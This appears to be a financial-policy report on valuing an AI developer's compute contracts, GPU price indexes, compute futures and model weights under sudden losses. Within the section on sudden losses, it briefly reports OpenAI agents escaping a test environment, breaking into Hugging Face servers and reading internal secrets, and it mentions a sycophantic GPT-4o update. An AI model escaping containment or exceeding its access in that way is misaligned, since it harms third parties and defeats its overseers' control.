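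The $500 billion headline figure for Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure plan, is misleading as a measure of OpenAI's own debt. CNA notes that OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

Cape Fear Advisors, drawing on reported accounts, puts OpenAI's total 2025 costs at $34 billion, about half of it paid to Microsoft, a major shareholder. AI developers' suppliers are often also their investors. Mint reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and will lend it up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches computing milestones.

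For a supplier, the formula has the opposite sign. If the market price falls by 30%, D's contracts are worth $45.5 billion to its suppliers, but only if D keeps paying. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes an investor who calls the infrastructure companies "the biggest guaranteed winners", but adds that they must first build or buy the capacity and bear the cost of delivering it. If Anthropic could not pay, TeraWulf would need other customers for its Kentucky campus. A supplier that also holds shares in a customer that cannot pay would lose on both the shares and the contract.

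According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, Anthropic may borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom by issuing convertible notes to cover lease payments, normally at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. The notes would help with cash but replace one debt with another.

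### Protection or burden

Developers have the most reason to sign compute commitments early when capacity is scarce. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as Tom's Hardware reports, so more capacity would have meant more sales. In the September quarter it had to buy $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

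According to the filing, Anthropic's $567 million third-quarter operating loss came mainly from buying $5.0 billion of short-term compute and from $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the filing's statement that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. If the multi-year price was even 12% lower, buying the same capacity early would have saved about $600 million and removed the loss. A long contract therefore protects a developer against increases in the price of compute.

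The argument against this is that Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. Usage-based sales brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer, and Kahn reports that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion it owes suppliers in the year from October.

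Whether the contracts are affordable could therefore depend on growth. Understanding AI, a newsletter, argues that Anthropic will easily be able to pay if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code is nearly saturated. Even at the September quarter's slower growth of 47%, revenue would pass $200 billion a year within three quarters, so the danger is that growth nearly stops. That would probably hit other developers too and leave few buyers for spare capacity.

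EconoTimes reports that Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic without enough revenue to pay for it. He said the company plans for demand near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. That rule is sensible, but it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of lower demand, and it depends on forecasts that outsiders can't check. He made these remarks before Anthropic signed its contracts with SpaceX.

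If Anthropic's revenue stopped tomorrow and it had no other costs, its $237 billion of cash would cover its scheduled compute payments until about early 2029, or longer if it cancelled the SpaceX deal. D's $40 billion would cover its payments for one year, or for about six weeks if D had first paid a $35 billion judgment from that cash.

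## Finding a price for computing capacity

The value of Developer D's contracts depends on the market price of computing over the next five years. Buyers and suppliers mostly negotiate that price in private, but several companies now publish daily indexes of the hourly rental price of GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most AI computing. The best-known indexes track two Nvidia chips, the H100 and its faster successor, the B200.

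### What the indexes measure

The simplest indexes start from advertised prices. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (Wong, 2026) tests one such benchmark, built on offers from the rental marketplace Vast.ai. The benchmark sorts each day's offers for a chip into as many as six groups, by type of site and size of machine, and takes the median of the groups' prices. When Wong deleted prices mainly from the cheapest groups, to imitate gaps in the data, the benchmark was off by about 8% on average. An 8% error in the price over five years would change the value of D's contracts by about $12 billion.

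Advertised prices can also be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two figures from mid-October. The $2.74 comes from actual rentals at neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. The median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. Suppose D's contracts work out at $3 per H100-hour. The two measures then give

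$40 billion × (2.74 ÷ 3 − 1) × 3.791 = −$13 billion

$40 billion × (3.53 ÷ 3 − 1) × 3.791 = +$27 billion

The contracts are a burden by the first measure and an asset by the second. The two values differ by $40 billion, which is more than D's book capital.

Indexes of actual deals differ in which deals they count. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes the indexes behind the futures that CME, an American exchange operator, plans to launch. The data company Silicon Data publishes these indexes, which cover only neoclouds' on-demand rents, meaning rents with no long commitment. Compute Desk (2026), a rival, uses private deals for bulk capacity reserved in advance. According to Transformer, it adjusts each deal for location and configuration and converts it to a common basis. These deals are closer to what D signs, but outsiders can't see them or check the adjustments. An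 hour on one H100 may also not equal an hour on another, since Silicon Data found that the performance of rented GPUs can vary by as much as 38%.

The biggest gap in the price data is the large cloud companies. Semafor reports that neither Silicon Data nor its competitor Ornn has access to the contracts of companies such as Google and Meta. Augment, an investment platform whose blog is a weak source, puts reserved H100 capacity at the largest clouds at around $7.50 an hour, at a time when neoclouds were charging little more than $2 without a reservation. Customers are probably paying some of the difference for reliability and support, so a regulator who applied the neocloud price to such a contract would record a large loss that was partly fictitious.

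Published indexes also omit Google's and Amazon's own chips. Even the daily prices that S&P Global Energy launched in December 2026 cover only four Nvidia models. Broadcom, Google and Amazon account for about $390 billion of the $644 billion in Anthropic's largest named contracts, and probably supply mostly chips that no published index covers.

### Rents since 2023

The purchase price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026). Rents peaked soon afterwards. The hourly rent for an H100 fell from $8 in early 2024 to less than $2 in late 2025, a drop of more than 75%, according to a Financial Times column published in Arabic by Al Bayan (2026).

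Rents then rose sharply in the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that H100 rents were up 40%, and attributed the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, the popularity of open models and new funding for AI companies. Semafor reported soon afterwards that rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, had doubled since February, and that H100 rents had risen 63% in a month, according to Ornn's data.

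Some of the increase did not last. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by October the H100 was only 35% above its January level by Ornn's figures, although the B200 was up 120% and the H200, an improved H100, was up 160%. Silicon Data's October prices were $2.77 an hour for the H100 and $5.86 for the B200.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a more recent implied B200 price of $9.52 an hour on 28 November. That is 62% above the October figure, but the two figures come from different methods, so they do not show that rents rose by that much in six weeks.

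Price swings of this size would dominate D's accounts. If all its capacity were H100s, a fall from $8 to $2 would make its contracts worth about −$114 billion. A rise from $2 to $2.77 would make them worth about $58 billion.

### Futures for computing

An index gives today's price, but D needs prices for the next five years. A futures market could provide some of them. In a futures contract, two parties fix a price now for a later date, and if the market price is different by then, one pays the other the difference. CME's planned contracts each cover 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for a month. A developer that bought an H100 contract at $2.77 an hour would receive $730 towards its higher rent if the index ended at $3.77.

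CME intends to list contracts up to 36 months ahead, so D's last two years would have no futures price. Those years account for about a third of the present value of its payments. To fully hedge the other three years, D would need more than 1.6 million H100 contracts for each month, probably far more than a new market could supply without moving the price.

CME and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced plans for compute futures in May 2026. ICE chose Ornn's index. CME Group (2026) set a launch date of 5 October, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, asked for public comments first. Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 20 October. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive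 questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

By September it was clear that CME would not have approval in time for its October date (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). In early December CME's website still listed the contracts as "pending regulatory review", and ICE's do not appear to have started trading either. Compute Desk announced on 3 December that futures based on its indexes were trading on a venue regulated in Cyprus under EU rules. Only professional members can trade there, and the market opened only this month, so it can't yet provide much evidence for a regulator.

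The CFTC has reasons for caution besides the novelty of compute derivatives. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that the agency named opaque pricing and market concentration as obstacles. Kutler (2026), in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*, quotes a compliance executive who points out that nobody has to report compute deals, so there is no public dataset on which to base an index. Kutler also reports that Silicon Data's investors include CME's venture arm and the trading firm DRW, whose founder, Don Wilson, co-founded a compute marketplace that supplies the company with some of its data. Wilson says the indexes are hard to manipulate, and he may be right, but he would profit from a busy market.

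According to Al Bayan's column, traders tried to create a similar market for internet bandwidth in 1999 but struggled to agree on a standard product, and the effort collapsed with its main backer, Enron. Supporters of compute futures point instead to West Texas crude, which sets prices for much of the oil trade despite being a small part of world output. That comparison depends on commercial users taking part, and Semafor argues that the largest cloud providers have little reason to, because they benefit from opaque prices.

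### Why the futures price has no anchor

For a good that traders can store, today's price limits the futures price. Suppose copper costs $100 today, and borrowing the money and storing the metal for a year costs $7. If the one-year futures price were $120, a trader could buy copper now, sell a futures contract, deliver the copper in a year and keep $13. Other traders would do the same until the gap closed, so the futures price can't stay far above $107.

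An hour of GPU time that goes unused today cannot be stored and delivered next year. The futures price of computing capacity could therefore be far above or below today's rent without giving anyone a sure profit.

*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a paper that proposes a pricing method, writes the price for delivery after T years, before allowing for the chance that the supplier fails, as

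forward price = today's price × e^((r + u − q − η)T)

where r is the interest rate, u the cost of reselling a contract, q the benefit of having capacity reserved, and η the rate at which newer chips make this one obsolete. The formula resembles the one for copper, but in this market no trader can enforce it. The paper accepts that no unique price follows, because nothing on the market lets a buyer offset a supplier's failure or the arrival of a new chip generation. It picks one price by convention, assuming that investors demand no extra return for the risks they cannot hedge.

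The paper sets η from chip makers' release schedules, at 0.25 a year for the first two and a half years after a successor arrives and 0.20 for the next two. It treats the other terms as roughly cancelling out. If D's contract price equalled today's rent and rents then followed this path, levelling off afterwards, its contracts would be worth about −$69 billion. But on the same path, H100 rents would have fallen by 22% in 2026, and they rose. The paper explains that η covers only obsolescence, while shortages and gluts move rents separately. That is reasonable, but D has to pay the contract price whatever makes rents fall.

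A post on a CFA UK forum describes another way to infer future prices, which is to compare rents for contracts of different lengths. If one year costs $3 an hour and two years cost an average of $2.70, the implied price for the second year is about $2.40, ignoring interest. A trader could lock in that price by renting for two years and subletting the first, but only if the supplier allows it.

Chinese quotes imply a much slower price decline than the paper's. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports October quotes for a server of eight H100s of 84,000 yuan a month over five years and 87,000 over one year. The five-year quote is 3% lower than the one-year quote, whereas the paper's path would imply a discount of roughly 30%. The quotes are weak evidence because they are asking prices from different regions of one country,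 but the size of the gap shows how much freedom a valuer has.

Even a busy futures market would not fully establish the value of D's contracts. Electricity, like computing capacity, is hard to store, and *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* (2026) explains that economists therefore mostly trace its forward prices to hedging pressure, meaning whether buyers or sellers are keener to fix a price in advance. If developers rushed to protect themselves, the futures price would rise above the expected rent, and D's contracts would look more valuable than they were. D would also still have to estimate the last two years itself, so the whole valuation would probably be Level 3.

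### How long do chips keep their value?

The same uncertainty affects the $10 billion of chips that D owns. Companies commonly write off AI chips over five or six years, but Kshirsagar (2025), a researcher at Princeton, argued that they last only one to three, though he said he was open to correction. He cited an unnamed Google architect who estimated that heavily used GPUs survive one to two years, or three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. He also argued that chips lose their commercial value before they break, since Nvidia's Blackwell systems run models four to five times faster than the H100.

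If D's chips are new, their assumed lifetime matters after a couple of years. Writing them off evenly over six years would leave $6.7 billion on the books after two years, while writing them off over three would leave $3.3 billion.

Rents in 2026 have so far supported the assumption of a longer useful life for chips. Asianet Newsable, relaying an analysis of Ornn's data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. Rents for every chip in the analysis were between 9% and 143% higher than a steady six-year decline would have predicted. Andreessen Horowitz led a $33 million investment in Ornn in June, so it had an interest in both the data and the conclusion. Still, Silicon Data's prices for the H100 also rose in 2026.

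These figures show that a chip can keep earning rent after newer ones overtake it. They do not refute the claim about physical wear, because a chip that fails leaves the rental market and is no longer counted in the index. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* offers an explanation for the continued earnings: an older chip becomes uneconomic for frontier work within 18 to 36 months because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but its owner can move it from training models to running them.

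How long a chip takes to pay for itself depends heavily on rental prices. An H100 bought for $40,000 would earn back its price in about seven months at $8 an hour, but would need more than two years at $2, before electricity and other costs. Neither a three-year nor a six-year schedule reflects this difference, so a regulator would learn more from current rents and resale quotes than from a company's depreciation policy.

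Resale prices are harder to find than rents. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running a large model on old GPUs that cost $60 each, quotes $600,000 for a new system with eight B200s, or $75,000 per chip including networking and other parts. It describes second-hand prices for H100s and A100s as volatile. Kutler reports that the marketplace Wilson co-founded opened a section for used GPUs in July, so better resale data may become available.

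### Broadcom's guarantee

Lenders who finance chips face this problem directly, and in one large deal they asked the chip supplier to share it. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, as UA.News reports. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the price the equipment fetches:

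Broadcom's payment = 0.725 × outstanding amount − sale price, or nothing if the result is negative

With $50 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion:

0.725 × $50 billion − $20 billion = $16.25 billion

$50 billion − $20 billion − $16.25 billion = $13.75 billion lost by the lenders

| Sale price, $ billion | Broadcom pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 36.25 | 0 | 13.75 |
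| 20 | 16.25 | 13.75 |
| 0 | 36.25 | 13.75 |

The lenders take the first losses, up to 27.5% of what they are owed, and Broadcom covers any losses beyond that. Broadcom's maximum liability could reach about $43 billion. The arrangement suggests that the lenders would not rely on resale value alone, even with Anthropic as the customer. It would not compensate the victims of an accident, because Broadcom pays the lenders.

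Anthropic's leased chips are TPUs, which Google designs with Broadcom. According to UA.News, an analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them. The aerospace plants' most specialised machines also had few potential users. Google is an obvious customer for the TPUs, since it runs its own models on them, but a seller with one likely buyer has little bargaining power.

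Broadcom's ability to pay is subject to wrong-way risk, meaning it would weaken in the same event that makes the payment necessary. Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump in AI demand, when chips would resell for less and Broadcom would be selling fewer new ones. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic will probably be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, when Broadcom expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips. A $43 billion payment looks affordable beside that revenue, but in a slump the revenue would be shrinking when the payment fell due.

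Broadcom may also hold up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which would lose value in the same slump. The two exposures should not both reach their maximum if they cover the same leases, because each lease payment the notes finance would reduce the guaranteed amount.

Guarantees from chip suppliers are becoming common. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes a programme in which Nvidia promises neoclouds a minimum revenue from renting out its GPUs. The Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Fortune that supplier guarantees may make each lender safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

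## How value can vanish suddenly

At the managers' decline rate of 0.90, Developer D's weights lose about 7% of their value in a month and 90% in two and a half years, which gives the developer time to train a successor or raise money. A sudden loss is a one-step fall in value caused by an event such as a theft, an accident or a government order. It could remove the same 90% in a day.

### Adding an event to the formula

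The formula V = C / (r + d) allows only for gradual decline. Let k be the yearly chance of an event that destroys a share L of whatever the weights are still earning. On any one day the chance of the event is about k/365, and the event would cut earnings by L, so the average cut is kL/365 a day. A small daily chance of a large cut therefore lowers expected earnings exactly as a slightly faster decline would, and the rate kL adds to d:

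expected earnings rate after t years = C × e^(−(d + kL)t)

Discounting at r and adding up the years, as before, gives

V = C / (r + d + kL)

Suppose the event happens once in twenty years on average, so k = 0.05, and destroys nine-tenths of earnings, so L = 0.9:

V = $60 billion / (0.10 + 0.90 + 0.045) = $57.4 billion

The risk lowers the value by only $2.6 billion, or about 4%. The event itself would take 90% of it.

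Because k and L enter the formula only as a product, very different risks produce the same value.

| Yearly chance k | Share destroyed L | Value of D's weights, $ billion | Loss if the event happens, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | 57.4 | 28.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 57.4 | 51.7 |

An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies can reasonably look only at the value, because a disaster at one company matters little to the whole portfolio. D's victims, however, can collect only from D, so a capital rule meant to protect them needs the information in the last column, which even an accurate valuation may not reveal.

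The formula assumes that k stays the same every year, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast. Nobody has a good estimate of k, and 0.05 is only an illustration. But the value of the weights is not very sensitive to k, and at k = 0.20 they would still be worth about $51 billion.

### What the usual methods miss

Valuers who use discounted cash flow often allow for disasters by raising the discount rate. D's valuer could allow for this one by raising the rate from 10% to 14.5%. A regulator who saw 14.5% in the report could not tell whether it allowed for a rare catastrophe or reflected cautious investors.

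Impairment tests deal with losses that have already happened. Under ASC 360, the American standard for long-lived assets, a company tests an asset when an event suggests it may not recover the asset's book value. D's books record the weights at zero, so its accounts would show no write-down even if the weights became worthless.

Suppose instead that a buyer of D had recorded the weights at $60 billion. The American test compares that figure with the total undiscounted cash the asset should bring in, which is $60 billion ÷ 0.90, or $66.7 billion. D's earnings could fall by 10%, reducing the value of the weights by $6 billion, and the buyer would still record no loss. The weights would fail the test after a 90% fall, but the capital to absorb that loss should have been in place beforehand.

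Banks measure trading risk with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example in 1% of ten-day periods. They usually estimate it from past prices. If D's event has a 5% yearly chance, three years of history have an 86% chance of containing no such event, so a model fitted to them would probably put the risk at zero. Even if the bank knew the true chance, value at risk would still leave out the event, because the event has only about a 0.2% chance of falling in any ten trading days, well below the 1% threshold.

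### What could cause a sudden loss

No frontier developer appears to have lost most of the value of its weights in a single event. The closest cases were partial losses or involved smaller companies.

| Event | Closest documented case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | American export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Anthropic switched both off for 19 days |
| Theft or leak | Weights of Meta's LLaMA posted online, March 2023 | Meta began publishing later models itself |
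| Order to delete a model | Federal Trade Commission settlement with the photo app maker Everalbum, 2021 | Everalbum had to delete its face recognition models |
| Safety failure | OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI delayed its next model |
| Rival's release | DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day and recovered by June |
| Funding stop | Stability AI, 2024 | New investors rescued it and suppliers forgave debts |

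### Orders that stop a model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, its most capable model. Three days later, it received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch them off for every customer to comply. It kept its other models running.

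Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the commerce secretary's letter, which required a licence for any transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, a person close to the company told The Irish Times for *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Lutnick gave no reason, but the apparent cause was a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws without any workaround. The government did not restrict OpenAI's comparable models, and Commerce Department agencies had tested and approved Fable days before its release.

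These details matter for estimating k. The order depended on one government's reaction to one report, and Anthropic's test results and compliance record would not have helped a valuer predict it. The end of the restrictions was also hard to predict. Exame's *Crise com governo dos EUA já mexeu no valuation pré-IPO da Anthropic* (2026) reports that the forecasting firm FutureSearch expected the models to return around 22 July, with January 2027 as its pessimistic case. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

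The loss from a suspension depends on its length. If D's weights earn nothing for s years and then resume at the level they would have reached anyway, the share of their value lost is

1 − e^(−(r + d)s)

With D's figures, r + d = 1.00.

| Length of suspension | Share of value lost | D's loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 19 days, as in June 2026 | 5% | 3.0 |
| 40 days, FutureSearch's central forecast | 10% | 6.2 |
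| Seven months, its pessimistic case | 44% | 26.5 |
| Permanent | 100% | 60.0 |

These are low estimates, because some customers would not come back. Anthropic's published policy gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but regulated businesses may need longer to test a replacement, according to Observer. An overnight order gives them no notice. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that the US military said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since an earlier dispute with the company. That dispute also led the president to order federal agencies to stop using the models.

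Investors treated the June order as a modest setback. Exame found that a contract tracking Anthropic's expected share price on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid fell 3.7% over the weekend. The contract is a weak signal because only about $8.6 million is outstanding. But the mild reaction made sense, since Claude Code, Anthropic's main source of revenue, ran on older models that the order did not cover.

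The timing also limited the loss, because Fable had been on sale for three days and few customers had moved to it. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter, so an order covering all of them would have stopped most of its sales. The same type of order can therefore have an L close to zero in one month and 0.8 a few months later.

Further orders are quite likely. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar actions could recur, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* described the administration as regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to partners the government had approved. However, a White House official told CNBC that the administration does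 not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Proposed laws would make such orders more predictable but no less damaging. ARI wants senior officials to be able to halt development or recall a deployed model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm to uphold it. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes a bill, the Frontier Act, that would allow suspensions when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Under either proposal, the orders that lasted would be those against models that really were dangerous, so D would face fewer small losses but about as many large ones.

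Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have ordered a recall so far. A European recall would not stop sales elsewhere. If a fifth of D's earnings came from the EU, a permanent recall there would cost D about $12 billion.

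### Theft, leaks and deletion

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) argues that attackers have more reason to steal weights as models become more powerful and more expensive to develop. Compressing the weights also makes them easier to smuggle out of a data centre. Anthropic warns of theft by foreign states and by insiders, including people hired under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer's own models are now a threat too. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

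No theft of a leading developer's best closed model is publicly known. The documented leaks involved models that their owners had already shared with others. LLaMA appeared online about a week after Meta started giving it to researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked an older Mistral model. Five months later, investors valued Mistral at nearly three times its December 2023 valuation.

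The loss would depend on who had the file. If thieves published D's weights, any company with chips could run the model, but companies that sold access to it would risk a lawsuit, so D would probably keep most large customers in countries where it could sue. A foreign state might instead keep the file secret and use it to train its own models, in which case D would lose its customers later and might not know why. Its managers could keep reporting $60 billion in good faith after the theft had made that figure wrong.

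An order to delete a model destroys the file itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has obtained several such orders in settlements. Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on children's data it had collected without their parents' permission. These were small models at companies that earned their money in other ways.

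The FTC has obtained no such order against a frontier developer, and the judge in Anthropic's copyright settlement declined to order the deletion of its models. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models in its 2023 lawsuit, which is still undecided. If D had to delete its model and needed six months to train a clean replacement, it would lose about $24 billion in earnings, plus the cost of training. Going back to an earlier model might not help, because D probably trained it on the same files.

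### Accidents, rivals and lenders

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during internal testing. Its agents ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI paused some model work and delayed its Astra model. In late September it held back another new model that had performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

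These events delayed future earnings but left current ones mostly intact. Developers have also withdrawn released models, but at little cost. In April 2025, OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively, and restored the previous version. A previous version is a good substitute when the fault is new, but a poor one when the fault is in a capability that all recent models share, such as finding software flaws.

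A rival's release takes customers from a developer without stopping its sales outright. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model with open weights on 20 January 2025, and its reasoning ability was close to that of the best American models. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day and it lost about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. Nvidia makes chips rather than models, and investors feared that cheap models would need fewer of its chips. By June they had changed their minds and its share price had recovered.

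No frontier developer had public shares at the time, so none had a daily market price. Their next funding rounds suggest that their values rose. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, more than three times its value a year earlier, and OpenAI at $300 billion, nearly twice its value the previous October. In July 2026 the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed US officials, who considered sanctions, although the model still lagged behind the best American models.

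These recoveries reflect the value of the firms more than the value of their weights. Investors were paying for future models, and R1 did not improve the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. A rival's release would affect the value of D's weights mainly through the decline rate, d. If the release raised d from 0.90 to 1.90, the weights' value would fall from $60 billion to $30 billion on the day the market understood this, though D's sales that day might hardly change.

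A funding stop works similarly. D could keep selling its current model, but without money to train a successor it would lose customers faster, and the training data it keeps for future models would be worth nothing to it. The clearest case is Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was struggling to pay its computing bills by early 2024. Its chief executive resigned in March. The Information, a technology news site, reported that new investors put in about $80 million that June, after suppliers agreed to forgive about $100 million of debts and release the company from about $300 million of future spending commitments. D's suppliers might make a similar bargain, since an insolvent customer cannot pay them, but D's contracts are worth hundreds of times as much as Stability AI's.

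### When the claim and the loss arrive together

All these events would hurt D's investors, but an accident would also leave D with people to compensate. D's weights therefore carry wrong-way risk, as Broadcom's guarantee does, because they would lose value just when D needed to sell them. Banks use the term for trades in which the other side is most likely to default when it owes the most.

Suppose an accident with D's model leads to the $50 billion judgment, so that claims of $70 billion face $50 billion from cash and chips. If D could sell the weights for the managers' $60 billion, everybody would be paid in full. After the accident they might bring $6 billion. Leaving aside the data and any claims from suppliers, victims would then collect

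$50 billion × (50 + 6) ÷ 70 = $40 billion

They would collect about $36 billion if D had no weights. The weights, which were worth $60 billion the day before the accident, therefore add about $4 billion to what they receive.

Even $6 billion may be too high. A buyer would be paying for a model that had just caused a disaster, and might worry about being sued if the model caused another. The government could also forbid the sale. The June letter to Anthropic required a licence for any transfer to a foreign person, so a similar order would exclude foreign buyers unless the government granted a licence.

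For a capital rule, the relevant value of the weights is their value on the days when D needs to sell them. Cash is worth the same on those days as on any other, but the formula's $57.4 billion is an average value for the weights over all days, and on nearly all of them D has no need to sell.

Wrong-way risk depends on the kind of claim, however. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement did not affect its models' abilities or its right to sell them. With claims like that, the weights might keep their value and help cover the payment. The link between a claim and a fall in the weights' value is strongest for the accidents that motivate a capital requirement, where the model itself does the damage.

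### A combined shock to Developer D

An accident could also lower the value of D's computing contracts. A 30% fall in the market price of compute would cost D $45.5 billion on those contracts. The managers' valuation of D's capital starts at $98 billion, with the contracts counted at zero.

| Developer D, $ billion | Change | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' valuation | | 98.0 |
| Weights lose 90% | −54.0 | 44.0 |
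| Compute prices fall 30% | −45.5 | −1.5 |

D starts with nearly twice the required $50 billion and ends up owing more than it owns, even before paying any victims. The compute shock alone would leave D with $52.5 billion, just enough to meet the requirement. The loss on the weights alone would leave it $6 billion short of the requirement. If D's chips also lost 30% of their value, its capital would be −$4.5 billion.

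The two losses would not always come together. If customers blamed D alone, they would move to its competitors, who would need more computing capacity to serve them. Compute prices might then hold or rise, and D could resell its capacity. The combined shock requires an event that reduces demand for the whole industry. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic's prospectus says that a serious incident at any frontier developer could "trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry". D could therefore suffer the combined shock because of another developer's accident, without having harmed anyone itself.

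The risk of insolvency depends heavily on how often the losses coincide. Suppose that in any year the event that hits D's weights has a 5% chance and a 30% fall in compute prices has a 20% chance. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in about 1% of years. If half of the events that hit the weights also brought that fall in compute prices, both would happen in 2.5% of years. A regulator who assessed each asset separately, as if the losses were unrelated, would then understate the risk of insolvency by more than half.

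### Mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008

Something similar happened with securities backed by American home loans. Many of these securities rarely traded, so banks valued them with models that relied on credit ratings and recent history. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that the rating agency Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. In April 2008 the Swiss bank UBS, which had written off more than $35 billion, told its shareholders that its risk models used five years of price data from a period of growth. None of those years contained a nationwide fall in house prices.

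The clearest price came from the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which agreed in July 2008 to sell bundles of mortgage-related debt with a face value of $30.6 billion to the private equity firm Lone Star for $6.7 billion, or 22 cents on the dollar. Merrill had valued them in its accounts at $11.1 billion about a month earlier, at the end of its second quarter. It also lent Lone Star about three-quarters of the price, with only the securities as collateral, so it was sure to keep less than 6 cents on the dollar in cash.

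| | Merrill Lynch's securities, 2008 | Developer D's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, $ billion | 30.6 (face value) | 60 (managers' valuation) |
| Value after the loss, $ billion | 6.7 | 6 |
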